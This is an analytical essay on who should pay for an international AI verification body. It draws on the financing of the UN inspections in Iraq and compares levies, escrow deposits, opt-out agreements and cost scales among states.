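According to the UN Security Council's *Provisional verbatim record of the two thousand nine hundred and ninety-fourth meeting* (1991), Iraq's delegate said his government rejected liability for the cost of destroying its chemical weapons. He offered to have Iraq destroy them itself under UN supervision, which he said would be quicker and cheaper. Yemen's delegate voted for the resolution but called the charge unjust, because the Council had imposed the destruction on Iraq and sanctions were already harming Iraq's people.

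Iraq's legal position was weak, since UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions. Its consent is harder to assess, because it accepted the ceasefire after losing a war and before the Council told it that it would have to pay for the inspections.

### Frozen assets and a near shutdown

At first the decision produced no money from Iraq. In 1991 the Council offered to let Iraq sell up to $1.6 billion of oil over six months if the buyers paid into a UN-controlled escrow account. Part of the money would have paid for inspections. Iraq declined, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Fact Sheet*, so UNSCOM had to rely on what governments gave or advanced. Some of those governments expected to get their money back. More than a decade later, UN accounts still listed $580,000 owed to Germany since 1992, because officials disagreed about whether Iraqi funds could repay it.

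In October 1992 the UN Security Council turned to Iraqi money that other countries had frozen. Its *Resolution 778 (1992)* ordered states to transfer the proceeds of Iraqi oil that buyers had paid for since sanctions began. The United Nations' *Iraqi oil revenues to be transferred* put the frozen assets at between $500 million and $1 billion. No state had to transfer more than $200 million or provide more than half of the total. Fourteen members voted for the resolution, and China abstained.

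The Council treated these transfers as a loan from Iraq's own accounts. Once Iraq resumed oil exports, the UN would use the proceeds to refill the accounts with interest. The resolution also protected the escrow account from lawsuits and exempted money that other creditors had a right to. These provisions made it easier for governments to hand over another state's assets, but some that had seized Iraqi oil proceeds had still transferred nothing by December 1996, according to a letter circulated by the United Nations (1996).

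Donors remained important. Deseret News' *U.N. panel with important task of watching Iraq is nearly broke* (1993) cited unnamed sources who said that Saudi Arabia had quietly contributed at least $30 million. A year later, a lack of funds delayed work on the inspectors' monitoring centre in Baghdad. Kuwait and the United States then pledged money, but UNSCOM's *Eighth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1994) warned that the pledges covered only the period to March 1995 and that such short-term funding could endanger the monitoring.

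By October 1996 UNSCOM had received no new money for more than six months. UNSCOM (1996) told the Council it would have to start shutting down its work in Iraq in January unless oil money arrived. It had spent close to $120 million since 1991, mostly from the frozen assets.

Governments had also lent aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much as the cash, so the inspections had cost around $360 million in total, or about $65 million a year. Germany provided three helicopters with their crews. Britain gave staff and equipment worth about £1 million a year but no money, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1996). An AI verification body that borrowed most of its experts could also publish a budget that understated its true cost, and it would depend on the lenders even if the inspected state paid all the cash costs.

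### A fixed share of oil revenue

The lasting solution was the "oil-for-food" programme. Under the UN Security Council's *S/RES/986 (1995)*, Iraq could sell up to $1 billion of oil every 90 days, mainly to buy food and medicine. Foreign buyers paid the full price into a UN escrow account, so the Iraqi government never held the money. The UN used the money for several purposes, including UNSCOM's operating costs, and could use up to $10 million every 90 days to repay the frozen assets.

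Iraq did not agree to the details until May 1996, and it exported the first oil in December, weeks before UNSCOM expected to begin closing. UNSCOM needed about $15 million in cash every six months, according to its *United Nations Special Commission*.

The UN's *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2006) gives the exact division of the money after December 2000, when the Council cut the share for war reparations from 30% to 25%. The amounts below apply those percentages to the $5.64 billion of oil that Iraq sold in the programme's twelfth phase, in 2002. Each phase lasted about six months.

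| Purpose | Share of oil revenue | Amount in the twelfth phase |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies for central and southern Iraq | 59.034% | $3,329 million |
| Supplies for northern Iraq | 13.000% | $733 million |
| War reparations | 25.000% | $1,410 million |
| UN administration | 2.215% | $125 million |
| Weapons inspection | 0.751% | $42 million |

UN documents usually round the inspectors' share to 0.8%. In the first phase, when Iraq sold $2.15 billion of oil, a share of 0.751% would have come to about $16 million, almost exactly what UNSCOM needed. The inspectors' income then grew with Iraq's oil sales, even though their work stopped when they left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes. They did not return until November 2002.

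In December 1999 the Council's resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and removed the limit on Iraq's oil sales. In the best phase, Iraq sold $9.6 billion of oil, and 0.751% of that is $72 million, nearly five times what UNSCOM had needed for six months. UNMOVIC was still preparing for inspections that Iraq would not allow.

Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil under the programme. If the inspectors' share was 0.751% throughout, they received about $480 million. A percentage of revenue was easy to collect, but it was not based on the cost of the work. The Council could have avoided the surplus by setting the budget first and taking only that amount from the account.

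### Who got the unspent money

The inspectors left again just before the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003. The invasion ended the oil payments, and the inspectors' account still held $345.9 million at the end of 2004.

By then Iraq had a new government, which wanted the money back. Its ambassador called UNMOVIC and the IAEA's Iraq work "irrelevant" and complained that UNMOVIC cost Iraq $12 million a year, according to RFE/RL. The Washington Times (2005) reported that UNMOVIC still had 47 professional staff. The complaint was fair because the agency no longer inspected anything in Iraq, but the Council had not ended UNMOVIC's mandate.

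The Council returned the money in stages. In June 2005 it approved the transfer of $200 million to a development fund for Iraq and used another $20.3 million to pay Iraq's UN dues, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Transfer of $200 Million from ESCROW Account* (2005). The UN Board of Auditors' *Report of the Board of Auditors* (2007) records that the Council later released $40 million for Iraq to buy a building for its UN mission and renovate its diplomats' premises. In May 2007 the Council approved smaller payments towards Iraq's debts to the UN and a UN agency, leaving about $63 million. It closed UNMOVIC the next month.

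Iraq therefore recovered most of the money the inspectors had not spent, but years late and under a different government. At $12 million a year, keeping UNMOVIC open from the invasion until its closure would have cost Iraq about $50 million.

### The cost to Iraqi civilians

Iraq's oil money paid for both the inspectors and humanitarian supplies for civilians. According to the United Nations, 1,379 approved contracts for those supplies, worth more than $2.56 billion, had no funding in October 2002. Meanwhile, the inspectors' account was building up a surplus. The $345.9 million left in it in 2004 would have covered only about 14% of those contracts, but it would still have bought a lot of food and medical equipment.

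Inspections were a small part of the burden on Iraq. Reparations took 33 times as much of the oil revenue, and the sanctions did far more damage than either. The UN office that ran the oil-for-food programme credited it with nearly doubling the food ration, from about 1,200 to 2,200 kilocalories a day. It also reported that malnutrition among young children in central and southern Iraq had halved between 1996 and 2002. The office was assessing its own work, but the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* also found general agreement that the programme had substantially eased the suffering without ending it.

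Defenders of the arrangement can also point out that Iraq's government turned down the first offers to let it sell oil in 1991, which delayed relief by five years. This is a good answer to the government's complaints, but it does little to answer those of civilians, who had no say in the decision.

### Inspectors who depended on sanctions

The funding gave UNSCOM an awkward financial stake in the sanctions. Under the ceasefire terms, the Council would lift the ban on Iraqi oil exports once Iraq had met its disarmament obligations, so a favourable report from the inspectors would have helped end the system that funded them.

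This probably did not influence the inspectors' findings. Many were on loan from governments and had jobs to return to, and Iraq had in fact hidden weapons work, as it admitted after August 1995. UNSCOM also expected Iraq to remain responsible for the cost of the inspections after the export ban ended, but the UN would have had no easy way to collect the money without control of Iraq's oil revenue.

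The inspectors' funding also depended on Iraq's cooperation. The oil-for-food programme needed renewal every six months, and the Iraqi government had to agree each time. Iraq could cut off the inspectors' income by refusing to sell oil, as it had done until 1996. Iraq would have lost much more money than UNSCOM, but a government willing to let its people go hungry could still make the threat.

### The oil-for-food scandal

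The wider Oil for Food programme became notorious for corruption. The US Government Accountability Office's *Lessons Learned from Oil for Food Program* (2006) estimates that it brought in more than $67 billion. The UN controlled the escrow account, but Iraq's state oil company chose the buyers, and the government chose most of the suppliers. Iraqi officials used this power to demand secret payments from both. A buyer who paid part of the price in secret put less into the escrow account, so the inspectors and the humanitarian programme both lost money.

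An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US central bank, found that the UN's internal auditors lacked the staff to monitor the programme. They had not reviewed the oil and humanitarian contracts because they wrongly believed this was not their job. But the inquiry found no misuse of the money set aside for overhead costs, and the UN had returned about $372 million for humanitarian needs, according to The Washington Times (2005).

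The scandal is therefore a stronger argument against letting a sanctioned government choose its trading partners than against charging it for inspections. An AI verification body that took a percentage of a state's sales would need auditors who could examine the contracts as well as the bank account.

### Could the Council do this to a major AI power?

The Council could charge Iraq for inspections because it could issue a binding order, Iraq was a defeated country under sanctions, and Iraq's main source of income passed through places and accounts that others controlled. None of these conditions would be easy to reproduce with the United States or China.

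Either country could veto a Council order to pay. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. The Council could in principle charge a state that has large data centres and no veto, if all five permanent members allowed it. But the order alone would not be enough. Iraq was legally liable for more than a year before the Council found a way to take any of its money.

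Iraq eventually cooperated because it needed the UN Security Council's permission to sell oil. The Council used the same leverage to protect reparations, warning in *Resolution 692 (1991)* that it would keep or restore the export ban if Iraq did not comply. Other states could restrict trade with the United States or China, but they would lose access to chips, AI models and large export markets. Few governments would accept those losses to collect a verification bill of tens of millions of dollars.

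Oil was also unusually easy to monitor. Iraq could export it under the programme only through one pipeline to Turkey and one sea terminal, where independent agents checked the quantities. AI companies, by contrast, can sell to customers at home, who pay through domestic banks that no foreign government controls. Other countries could intercept what their own residents pay for American or Chinese AI services, but this would charge the companies more than the state.

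Assets held abroad are more vulnerable, and a veto does not protect them. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves without a Security Council resolution, and in 2024 the European Union began sending income earned on some of that money to Ukraine. China also keeps large reserves abroad. The United States is less exposed because other countries hold their reserves in dollars. But Western governments acted against Russia because it had invaded a neighbour. Unpaid AI dues would be a much smaller offence, and seizing assets over them would be a far more extreme response that would also invite retaliation.

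The escrow account is the part of the Iraqi system that an AI treaty could use without coercion. Each member could deposit two years' dues with a bank in a third country when it joined, and the verification body could draw on the deposit if the member stopped paying. Like Iraq's frozen assets, the account would need protection from lawsuits, which the treaty would have to provide. States that stayed out of the treaty would not have to make a deposit, and a member could refuse to refill its own, but the inspectors would have two years to find other money.

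## Who pays in the AI bodies and draft agreements of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence and gave it no new money. The panel's 40 members review existing research and write a yearly report on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. The panel does no verification and, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, does not set or enforce rules.

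The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the secretary-general to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates". In practice, he has to find the staff in offices that members already pay for. The resolution also encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, probably helped by the fact that it imposed no new charge on members.

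The consensus lasted less than six months. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost it 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also said the selection had not been transparent and her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

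The charge of overreach is weak against a panel that only writes reports, because Article 13 of the UN Charter requires the General Assembly to initiate studies on international cooperation. The charge would be stronger against a UN body that inspected data centres. The American complaint was not about money, so a cheaper panel would not have resolved it.

Earlier that month, a journalist pointed out that the UN had no resources and asked how it would support the panel. Guterres replied, in *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" for a cause of global interest. He also expected members to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules. When the next journalist asked why he thought the United States would pay, he said it was a matter of obligations,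 not confidence. His expectations were partly met when members changed the rule on returning unspent money in June and the United States paid some of its arrears in September.

Meanwhile the panel's secretariat has relied on borrowed staff, including people from the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. The union and UNESCO have their own budgets, so three organisations share the cost, and an objecting state cannot easily work out how much to withhold. Spain offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting.

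The borrowed staff who support the panel, however, have less time for their other work, and the panel has no approved budget of its own to defend when the UN freezes recruitment. The Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate at a review in 2027.

A Lawfare review of the budgets of 20 international organisations argues that an AI organisation should be able to perform its core functions even if it lost all its voluntary contributions. The scientific panel could probably manage that, because 40 experts can write a report with a small secretariat, but an inspectorate would find it much harder. UNSCOM, the UN weapons inspectorate in Iraq, nearly closed for lack of cash even though governments lent it many of its experts and most of its equipment.

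### The Shanghai organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, has its own treaty, so only states that join can owe it anything. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed the treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

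China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia published its acceptance on 18 November, according to Гармаева's *Правительство приняло соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026).

The World AI Cooperation Organisation will help countries exchange AI technology, coordinate their national strategies and run joint research and teaching projects, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. None of this involves checking whether anyone keeps to a limit on AI development.

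It is less clear how the 38 founding members will share the cost. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke on 9 November about getting the organisation running and helping developing countries, but did not mention dues, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). The summary by Клерк.ру does not mention dues either.

The voting rules give some idea of who could control a budget. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that the treaty creates a decision-making Council and a Secretariat. At least two-thirds of the members must be present for a decision. They decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, so 18 votes could be enough, fewer than half the membership. If the same rule covers the budget, China has no veto over it.

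China would still pay most of the bill on any scale that resembled the UN's. Its share would be about 60% even if Russia and every developing country in the Group of 77 joined. China could then complain, as American officials do about the UN, that it pays far more than anyone else for a single vote. But as host and founder it would have plenty of informal influence, and it could bring the organisation close to collapse by withholding its dues.

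Relying so heavily on one funder is less of a problem for training courses than it would be for inspections. If the organisation later took on verification, the United States could portray it as China's inspectorate.

### A draft agreement with two payers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to stop the race to build superintelligence, has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would pay together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two rivals. The coalition would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, require approval for those above 10²², and put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025,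 so many sites would need inspectors.

Two bodies would run the system. An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy and adopts the budget. A Coalition Technical Body tracks chips and monitors how operators use them. The one-sentence finance clause requires Council members to pay assessed contributions to the regular budget, on a scale the Council determines. Other countries that sign the agreement accept its limits and inspections but do not have to contribute to that budget.

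This avoids two of the UN's problems. Small payers cannot use a majority to impose a budget on large ones, and nobody has to bill a state that opposed the project. In return, the other parties get no vote on spending, although the Council may invite some of them to its discussions. Countries that accept inspectors without a vote might well prefer to pay something and have a say.

The clause becomes fragile if one of the two payers stops paying. If they split a $200 million budget equally and one pays nothing, the Technical Body loses $100 million. The other country could donate the missing half, but it could not change the scale of contributions or adopt the next year's budget alone, because the Council takes such decisions by consensus. The article on the coalition's institutions and finances contains no penalty for arrears, so the country that stopped paying would keep its veto over the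 budget and over the Technical Body's decisions. It could also refuse to approve challenge inspections, which one party requests because it suspects another.

Adding members to the Council would spread the financial risk. With five equal payers, losing one would cost the Technical Body 20% of its income instead of half. But each new member would gain a veto, so five governments could block the budget instead of two.

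The draft has some protection against a collapse. The United States and China would keep gathering their own intelligence alongside the Technical Body, so neither would depend entirely on the common budget. Training runs between the two thresholds would also need written approval from on-site inspectors representing both countries. If there were no money to send those inspectors, nobody could lawfully start such a run, including developers in the country that had stopped paying. The shortage would do most harm to the search for hidden chips and undeclared training runs, because the people hiding them would not seek approval.

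The risk of losing the agreement also puts pressure on states to pay. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party can suspend a treaty if the other side commits a material breach, and it might argue that refusing to pay for verification is one. A government that valued the limits on its rival would be foolish to risk them to save $100 million, but one that wanted to leave the agreement could cut its payments first and let inspections weaken before it openly withdrew.

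Some small additions would make this harder. The previous year's budget could continue automatically when the Council fails to adopt a new one, and each country could deposit two years' dues in advance. The agreement could also suspend a non-payer's veto over budget decisions, but the two powers would probably resist that, since the veto is much of the reason the arrangement is acceptable to them.

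An older method needs no common budget. In the American and Soviet agreements on nuclear missiles, which Scher and colleagues cite as precedents, each side was responsible for its own verification, so neither could stop the other's inspectors by withholding dues. This suits two rich countries with large intelligence services, but the other parties would have to rely on what the United States and China chose to tell them.

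### Opting out of the bill in the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states and separate from the European Union, can use a procedure called a partial agreement when some members do not want to pay for a particular activity. The Committee of Ministers, on which every member sits, first authorises the activity by a two-thirds vote. The states that want to take part then adopt the agreement and pay for it from a separate budget. In an "enlarged" partial agreement, states from outside the organisation can join and pay too.

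A Council of Europe member that dislikes an activity can vote to let it go ahead without joining or paying for it, whereas a UN member that votes for a new body also commits itself to help pay for it.

The organisation used this procedure in May 2023 to create a register of damage caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The register, in The Hague, records claims from people, companies and public bodies, but does not decide them or pay compensation. The UN General Assembly had recommended a register in November 2022 by 94 votes to 14, with 73 abstentions. More than 40 states and the European Union joined the partial agreement instead of creating a UN body that every member would have to fund. Hungary and Turkey did not join at the launch and did not have to contribute.

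Russia owed nothing either, because the Council of Europe had expelled it in 2022. Ukraine's supporters paid, whereas Iraq itself had to pay after the Gulf War.

In June 2025, Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to create a special tribunal on the crime of aggression, for which they planned similar funding. A second enlarged partial agreement would bring together the states willing to finance the tribunal and oversee its administration. States would join voluntarily but then owe yearly contributions, which provide steadier income than donations. Because a court needs judges, prosecutors and security for many years, the tribunal will test whether a voluntary group of payers can fund a body much more expensive than a register.

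The countries behind the September 2026 call for an AI institution could copy this model by seeking the General Assembly's political support, creating the body among themselves and allowing other states to join. Objecting states would owe nothing, so they would have less reason to oppose the body in the UN's budget committee.

If states can opt out of paying, even a government that approves of AI inspections may leave its neighbours to pay for them. The founders could discourage this by reserving detailed inspection reports, staff posts and votes for paying members. If the largest economies opted out, the remaining members would have to cover their share. States that opted out of paying would usually opt out of inspections too, which would do much more harm if they were the United States or China than if they had small AI industries.

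The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, has the opposite rule. Its Economic Court ruled in 2026 that members must pay their shares of the common budget that funds the Commonwealth's bodies, even if they do not take part in the bodies' work, according to РАПСИ's *Экономический суд СНГ разъяснил порядок финансирования органов Содружества* (2026).

Both rules are defensible, but founders have to choose one before the first dispute. The Commonwealth's rule keeps money coming in from members that lose interest, and the European rule makes it easier to begin without everyone's support. An AI treaty could combine them by letting states choose whether to join and then charging members for all of the body's work, including the parts they dislike.

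### A levy on AI investment

AI companies have more money than most of the governments that might found a verification body. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, by Koivula and Tlaie (2025), proposes that the leading companies each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Capital spending is money for long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. A company that spends between $19 billion and $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which the proposal compares with what large American companies pay their financial auditors.

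The fund would pay outside experts to test AI models, but the same levy could finance inspectors to enforce a treaty. Five companies paying these rates would provide between $50 million and $250 million a year. The middle of that range is more than the OPCW's budget and would pay for a substantial inspectorate. The income would also grow as companies built more data centres, at roughly the same time as the inspectors' workload.

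Companies normally pay the firms that audit their accounts, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions of dollars from it as a consultant, and overlooked signs of the fraud that ruined Enron. An AI tester that depends on one developer for most of its income has a similar reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie add that testers may own shares in the companies they assess or hope to work for them later.

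Their main safeguard is that the fund, not the company, chooses and pays the tester. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and testers would have to meet set standards and could not work on the same company indefinitely. Testers would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

A pooled fund holds up well against pressure from a single company but less well against pressure from all of them, because they would share an interest in lenient tests. If contributions were voluntary, the companies could all cut them after a few embarrassing reports. In practice, a government would have to make the levy compulsory, because that requires legal power over the companies.

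Capital spending is also awkward to charge. A developer that rents its computing power may own few data centres, so the levy would fall on the data centres' owner. The owner could pass the cost on to its customers, but thousands of them might have nothing to do with frontier AI. A treaty would need rules for dividing a data centre's cost between AI and other uses, and companies would have a reason to assign as much as possible to other uses. A charge per AI chip might be simpler, since inspectors would be counting the chips anyway.

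### A billion dollars in escrow

In June 2026, the open letter *An IAEA for AI*, addressed to two researchers at Anthropic, suggested that the company give about $1 billion to start an international verification agency. The agency would have its own treaty, like the IAEA, so no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its creation. It would first commission the verification methods it would later use. The letter is one person's proposal, not an offer from Anthropic.

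A $1 billion gift would fund the agency's early years, when it has research to pay for and few members to bill. Spread over ten years, it would provide $100 million a year, about the size of the OPCW's annual budget. The money could also arrive before any parliament had ratified a treaty.

The obvious objection is capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The letter compares the gift to the Gates Foundation's large donations to the World Health Organization, which have led critics to worry that a private donor can set a UN agency's priorities. The AI case would be worse because the agency would be inspecting its donor. Even without corruption, its staff might avoid a dispute with the company while they hoped for a second gift, and rival companies could dismiss any finding against them as the work of a competitor's agency.

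The letter proposes two safeguards. The money would stay in escrow until a set number of other contributors had joined. Companies would also have to contribute to be recognized as legitimate frontier developers, which would give every leading company a reason to pay.

The escrow condition protects Anthropic from paying alone, but it does little to limit Anthropic's influence. If nine other companies gave $10 million each, the agency would have ten donors, as the rule might require, but Anthropic would have provided 92% of the money. A limit on each donor's share would work better than a minimum number of donors. If no company could provide more than a fifth of the total, the agency could not accept Anthropic's full $1 billion until others had given $4 billion.

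The second safeguard only works if companies value recognition. They would care about it if governments bought AI services only from recognised developers, and much less if the reward was a better reputation. The letter also lists "a hand in writing the rules" among the benefits for companies that pay, which is very close to the influence that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. Rule-makers will need companies' technical knowledge, but companies can provide it through open consultation without paying for a role in drafting.

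Such a gift would be safer if it paid only for research and equipment and gave the donor no continuing role. The company could make a single irrevocable payment, and the agency could bar further gifts from any company it inspects. Governments would then have to pay the inspectors' salaries from the start, which would show whether they wanted the agency enough to fund it.

### Europe's fee on large platforms

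The European Union already makes technology companies pay for their own supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms, the European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year the Commission estimates the cost of this work and divides it among the companies. A company's share depends mainly on its number of users, but cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year.

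This arrangement carries less risk of capture than a gift because the companies must pay, do not choose the officials who supervise them, and get no extra influence by paying more. The Commission also bases the charge on the cost of the work, so a rise in the companies' income does not create a surplus like the one in the Iraqi inspectors' account.

Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023. Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, even if they had many users and needed a lot of supervision, and that this left others with a disproportionate share. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' fees, but for a procedural reason. The Commission had adopted its method for counting users in those decisions. The Court held that the method was an essential part of the calculation, so the Commission should have used a delegated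 act, a more formal type of EU rule that the European Parliament and member governments can block.

The fee remained after the ruling, and the companies did not get an immediate refund. The Court kept the effects of the decisions in place for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method in the proper form. Supporters of an AI levy can take some comfort that the principle of charging companies for supervision survived. But two of the largest payers overturned their bills over how to count users. Counting AI chips or dividing up capital spending would give companies at least as much to dispute, so the founders should put the method in the treaty or an annex that members formally approve.

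Meta's complaint about loss-making companies would matter even more in AI, where a developer can spend heavily for years before making a profit. The figures below are for three imaginary developers.

| Developer | AI capital spending | Net income | Levy of 0.05% on spending | Ceiling of 0.05% on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable, owns its data centres | $100 billion | $60 billion | $50 million | $30 million |
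| Loss-making, owns its data centres | $20 billion | below zero | $10 million | 0 |
| Loss-making, rents its computing power | almost none | below zero | almost 0 | 0 |

The third developer could train a model as dangerous as the others' and pay almost nothing under either formula. A charge based on the computing power a developer uses, whether owned or rented, would apply to all three.

The European fee also applies to foreign companies, which matters when their governments refuse to contribute. Meta is American and TikTok's parent company is Chinese, yet both owe the fee because they serve European users. A group of states with large markets could likewise charge American and Chinese AI companies for verification without the consent of either government. They would collect the money under their own laws and pass it to the verification body, perhaps as part of their assessed contributions.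 If a company refused to pay, the states could fine it or restrict its sales.

The American government might retaliate, just as it has threatened tariffs over European digital rules. A company could also leave a small market to avoid the levy, so the method depends on enough large economies taking part. Paying the levy would not give inspectors access to a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The states collecting it could make access a further condition of selling in their markets, but a company could not admit foreign inspectors if its own government forbade it.

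## A worked budget for an AI verification body with refusing states

Before choosing among these sources of money, the founders would need to know roughly how much to raise. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI verification body costs $200 million a year. That is enough to work out what each state would owe and how much damage a refusal would do.

### Why $200 million

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024), the Lawfare review of 20 organisations, estimated that an AI organisation that only summarised the science might need $5 million to $50 million a year. One that enforced standards might need $50 million to $500 million. The budgets of the test-ban commission, the OPCW and the IAEA's safeguards all fall within the second range.

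An AI inspectorate would also have to buy things that older inspectorates do not need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of equipment for checking how states use AI chips: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Many of these tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them, so the budget has to cover research. It also has to cover the trusted computing clusters on which inspectors would rerun declared jobs.

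| Item | $ million a year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, analysts and their support | 75 | about 400 staff, at roughly the OPCW's total cost per employee |
| Monitoring devices | 30 | 200 sites at $150,000 each |
| Trusted computing clusters | 40 | 4,000 chips of the H100 class, replaced every five years |
| Research, including attempts to defeat the tools | 35 | a round figure |
| Administration, legal work, whistleblower protection | 20 | a round figure |
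| **Total** | **200** | |

At about $31,000 each, the 4,000 chips would cost $125 million, or $25 million a year over five years. The other $15 million would pay for servers, electricity and guards. This is a small cluster for the industry. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100 chips. Inspectors with 4,000 could rerun at most one chip-hour in every 5,000. That might be enough for unpredictable spot checks, but an agreement that required more thorough checks would push the budget towards the top of Curl's range. At $500 million, every dollar figure below would be two and a half times as large and the percentages would stay the same.

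The budget comes to $10 a year for each H100-equivalent, so no government with a large AI industry could plausibly claim it couldn't pay. Curl doubts that money is the main obstacle. The few countries that control the supply of AI chips can set rules through export controls, and they have little reason to hand that power to an international body.

### Three ways to divide the bill

The first two scales are the UN's own. The General Assembly set the regular rates for 2025 to 2027, and the second column of the table below uses the 2026 figures from the UN's list of peacekeeping rates.

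The third scale charges each state according to its share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Spain represents a mid-sized economy. Good figures for single countries of that size are scarce, so its computing share here is a guess. Data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) put the European Union at about 4% of known computing capacity in July 2025. Spain owes 8.5% of the EU members' combined UN dues, and if it also has 8.5% of their computing, its share of the world total is about 0.35%. Malawi represents a poor state and is assumed to have no AI data centres.

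| | Regular scale | Peacekeeping scale | Computing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $44.0 million | $52.3 million | $144 million |
| China | $40.0 million | $47.5 million | $20 million |
| Spain | $3.8 million | $3.8 million | about $0.7 million |
| Malawi | $6,000 | $600 | 0 |

The United States and China would owe almost the same amount on either UN scale. On the computing scale, the American bill would be seven times the Chinese one, and China would pay half of what it would on the regular scale. The EU's 27 members would save even more, with their combined bill falling from $44 million on the regular scale to about $8 million on the computing scale. Japan would probably prefer the computing scale too. It would owe $13.9 million on the regular scale, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that Japan, Germany and France had only marginal shares of the world's large AI clusters.

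### Charging by computing share

The case for the third scale is that it charges the states where inspectors would work. Other organisations already charge in a similar way. Curl points out that the International Maritime Organization bases its dues on the tonnage of each member's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization on each member's trade. The American bill of $144 million is large compared with what the UN scales would charge, but it is only 0.02% of the roughly $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment estimates the largest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026.

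Most countries would pay nothing. Only 32 countries host data centres suited to advanced AI development, and more than 150 have none, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Schaefer's complaint about who votes and who pays would then be much stronger than it is at the UN. A minimum fee of $2,000, the amount due at the lowest regular rate, would do little to answer it.

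The scale is fragile because one country provides so much of the money and because there is no agreed way to measure each country's share. China's bill could be almost four times as large under one measure as under another.

| What the scale counts | China's share | China's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 | just over 5% | about $10 million |
| Computing power supplied to China since 2022 | about 10% | $20 million |
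| Electrical capacity of AI data centres in 2026 | 11.5% | $23 million |
| Known AI clusters in July 2025 | 17.6% | $35 million |
| Number of AI chips supplied since 2022 | 18% | $36 million |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI, and the third from the *Compute Forecast* by Europe 2031, a scenario project. China does worse under the electricity measure because its chips use more power for the same work. The fourth row uses the Federal Reserve figures, which cover only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and probably undercount China. The last row comes from Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's data. China would argue for the first measure and the United States for the last. Governments also dispute national income statistics, but those are calculated by an agreed method.

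The body would also have to decide whom to bill for rented computing. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets about a fifth of its AI computing from data centres abroad, and that the rented part useful for the most advanced models equals roughly 1.2 million H100s. At $10 per H100, the annual fee would be $12 million, which the body could charge either to China or to the countries where the chips are. Billing the host countries is easier because inspectors can count the chips in a building, but a country such as Malaysia might reasonably object to paying for checks on Chinese developers.

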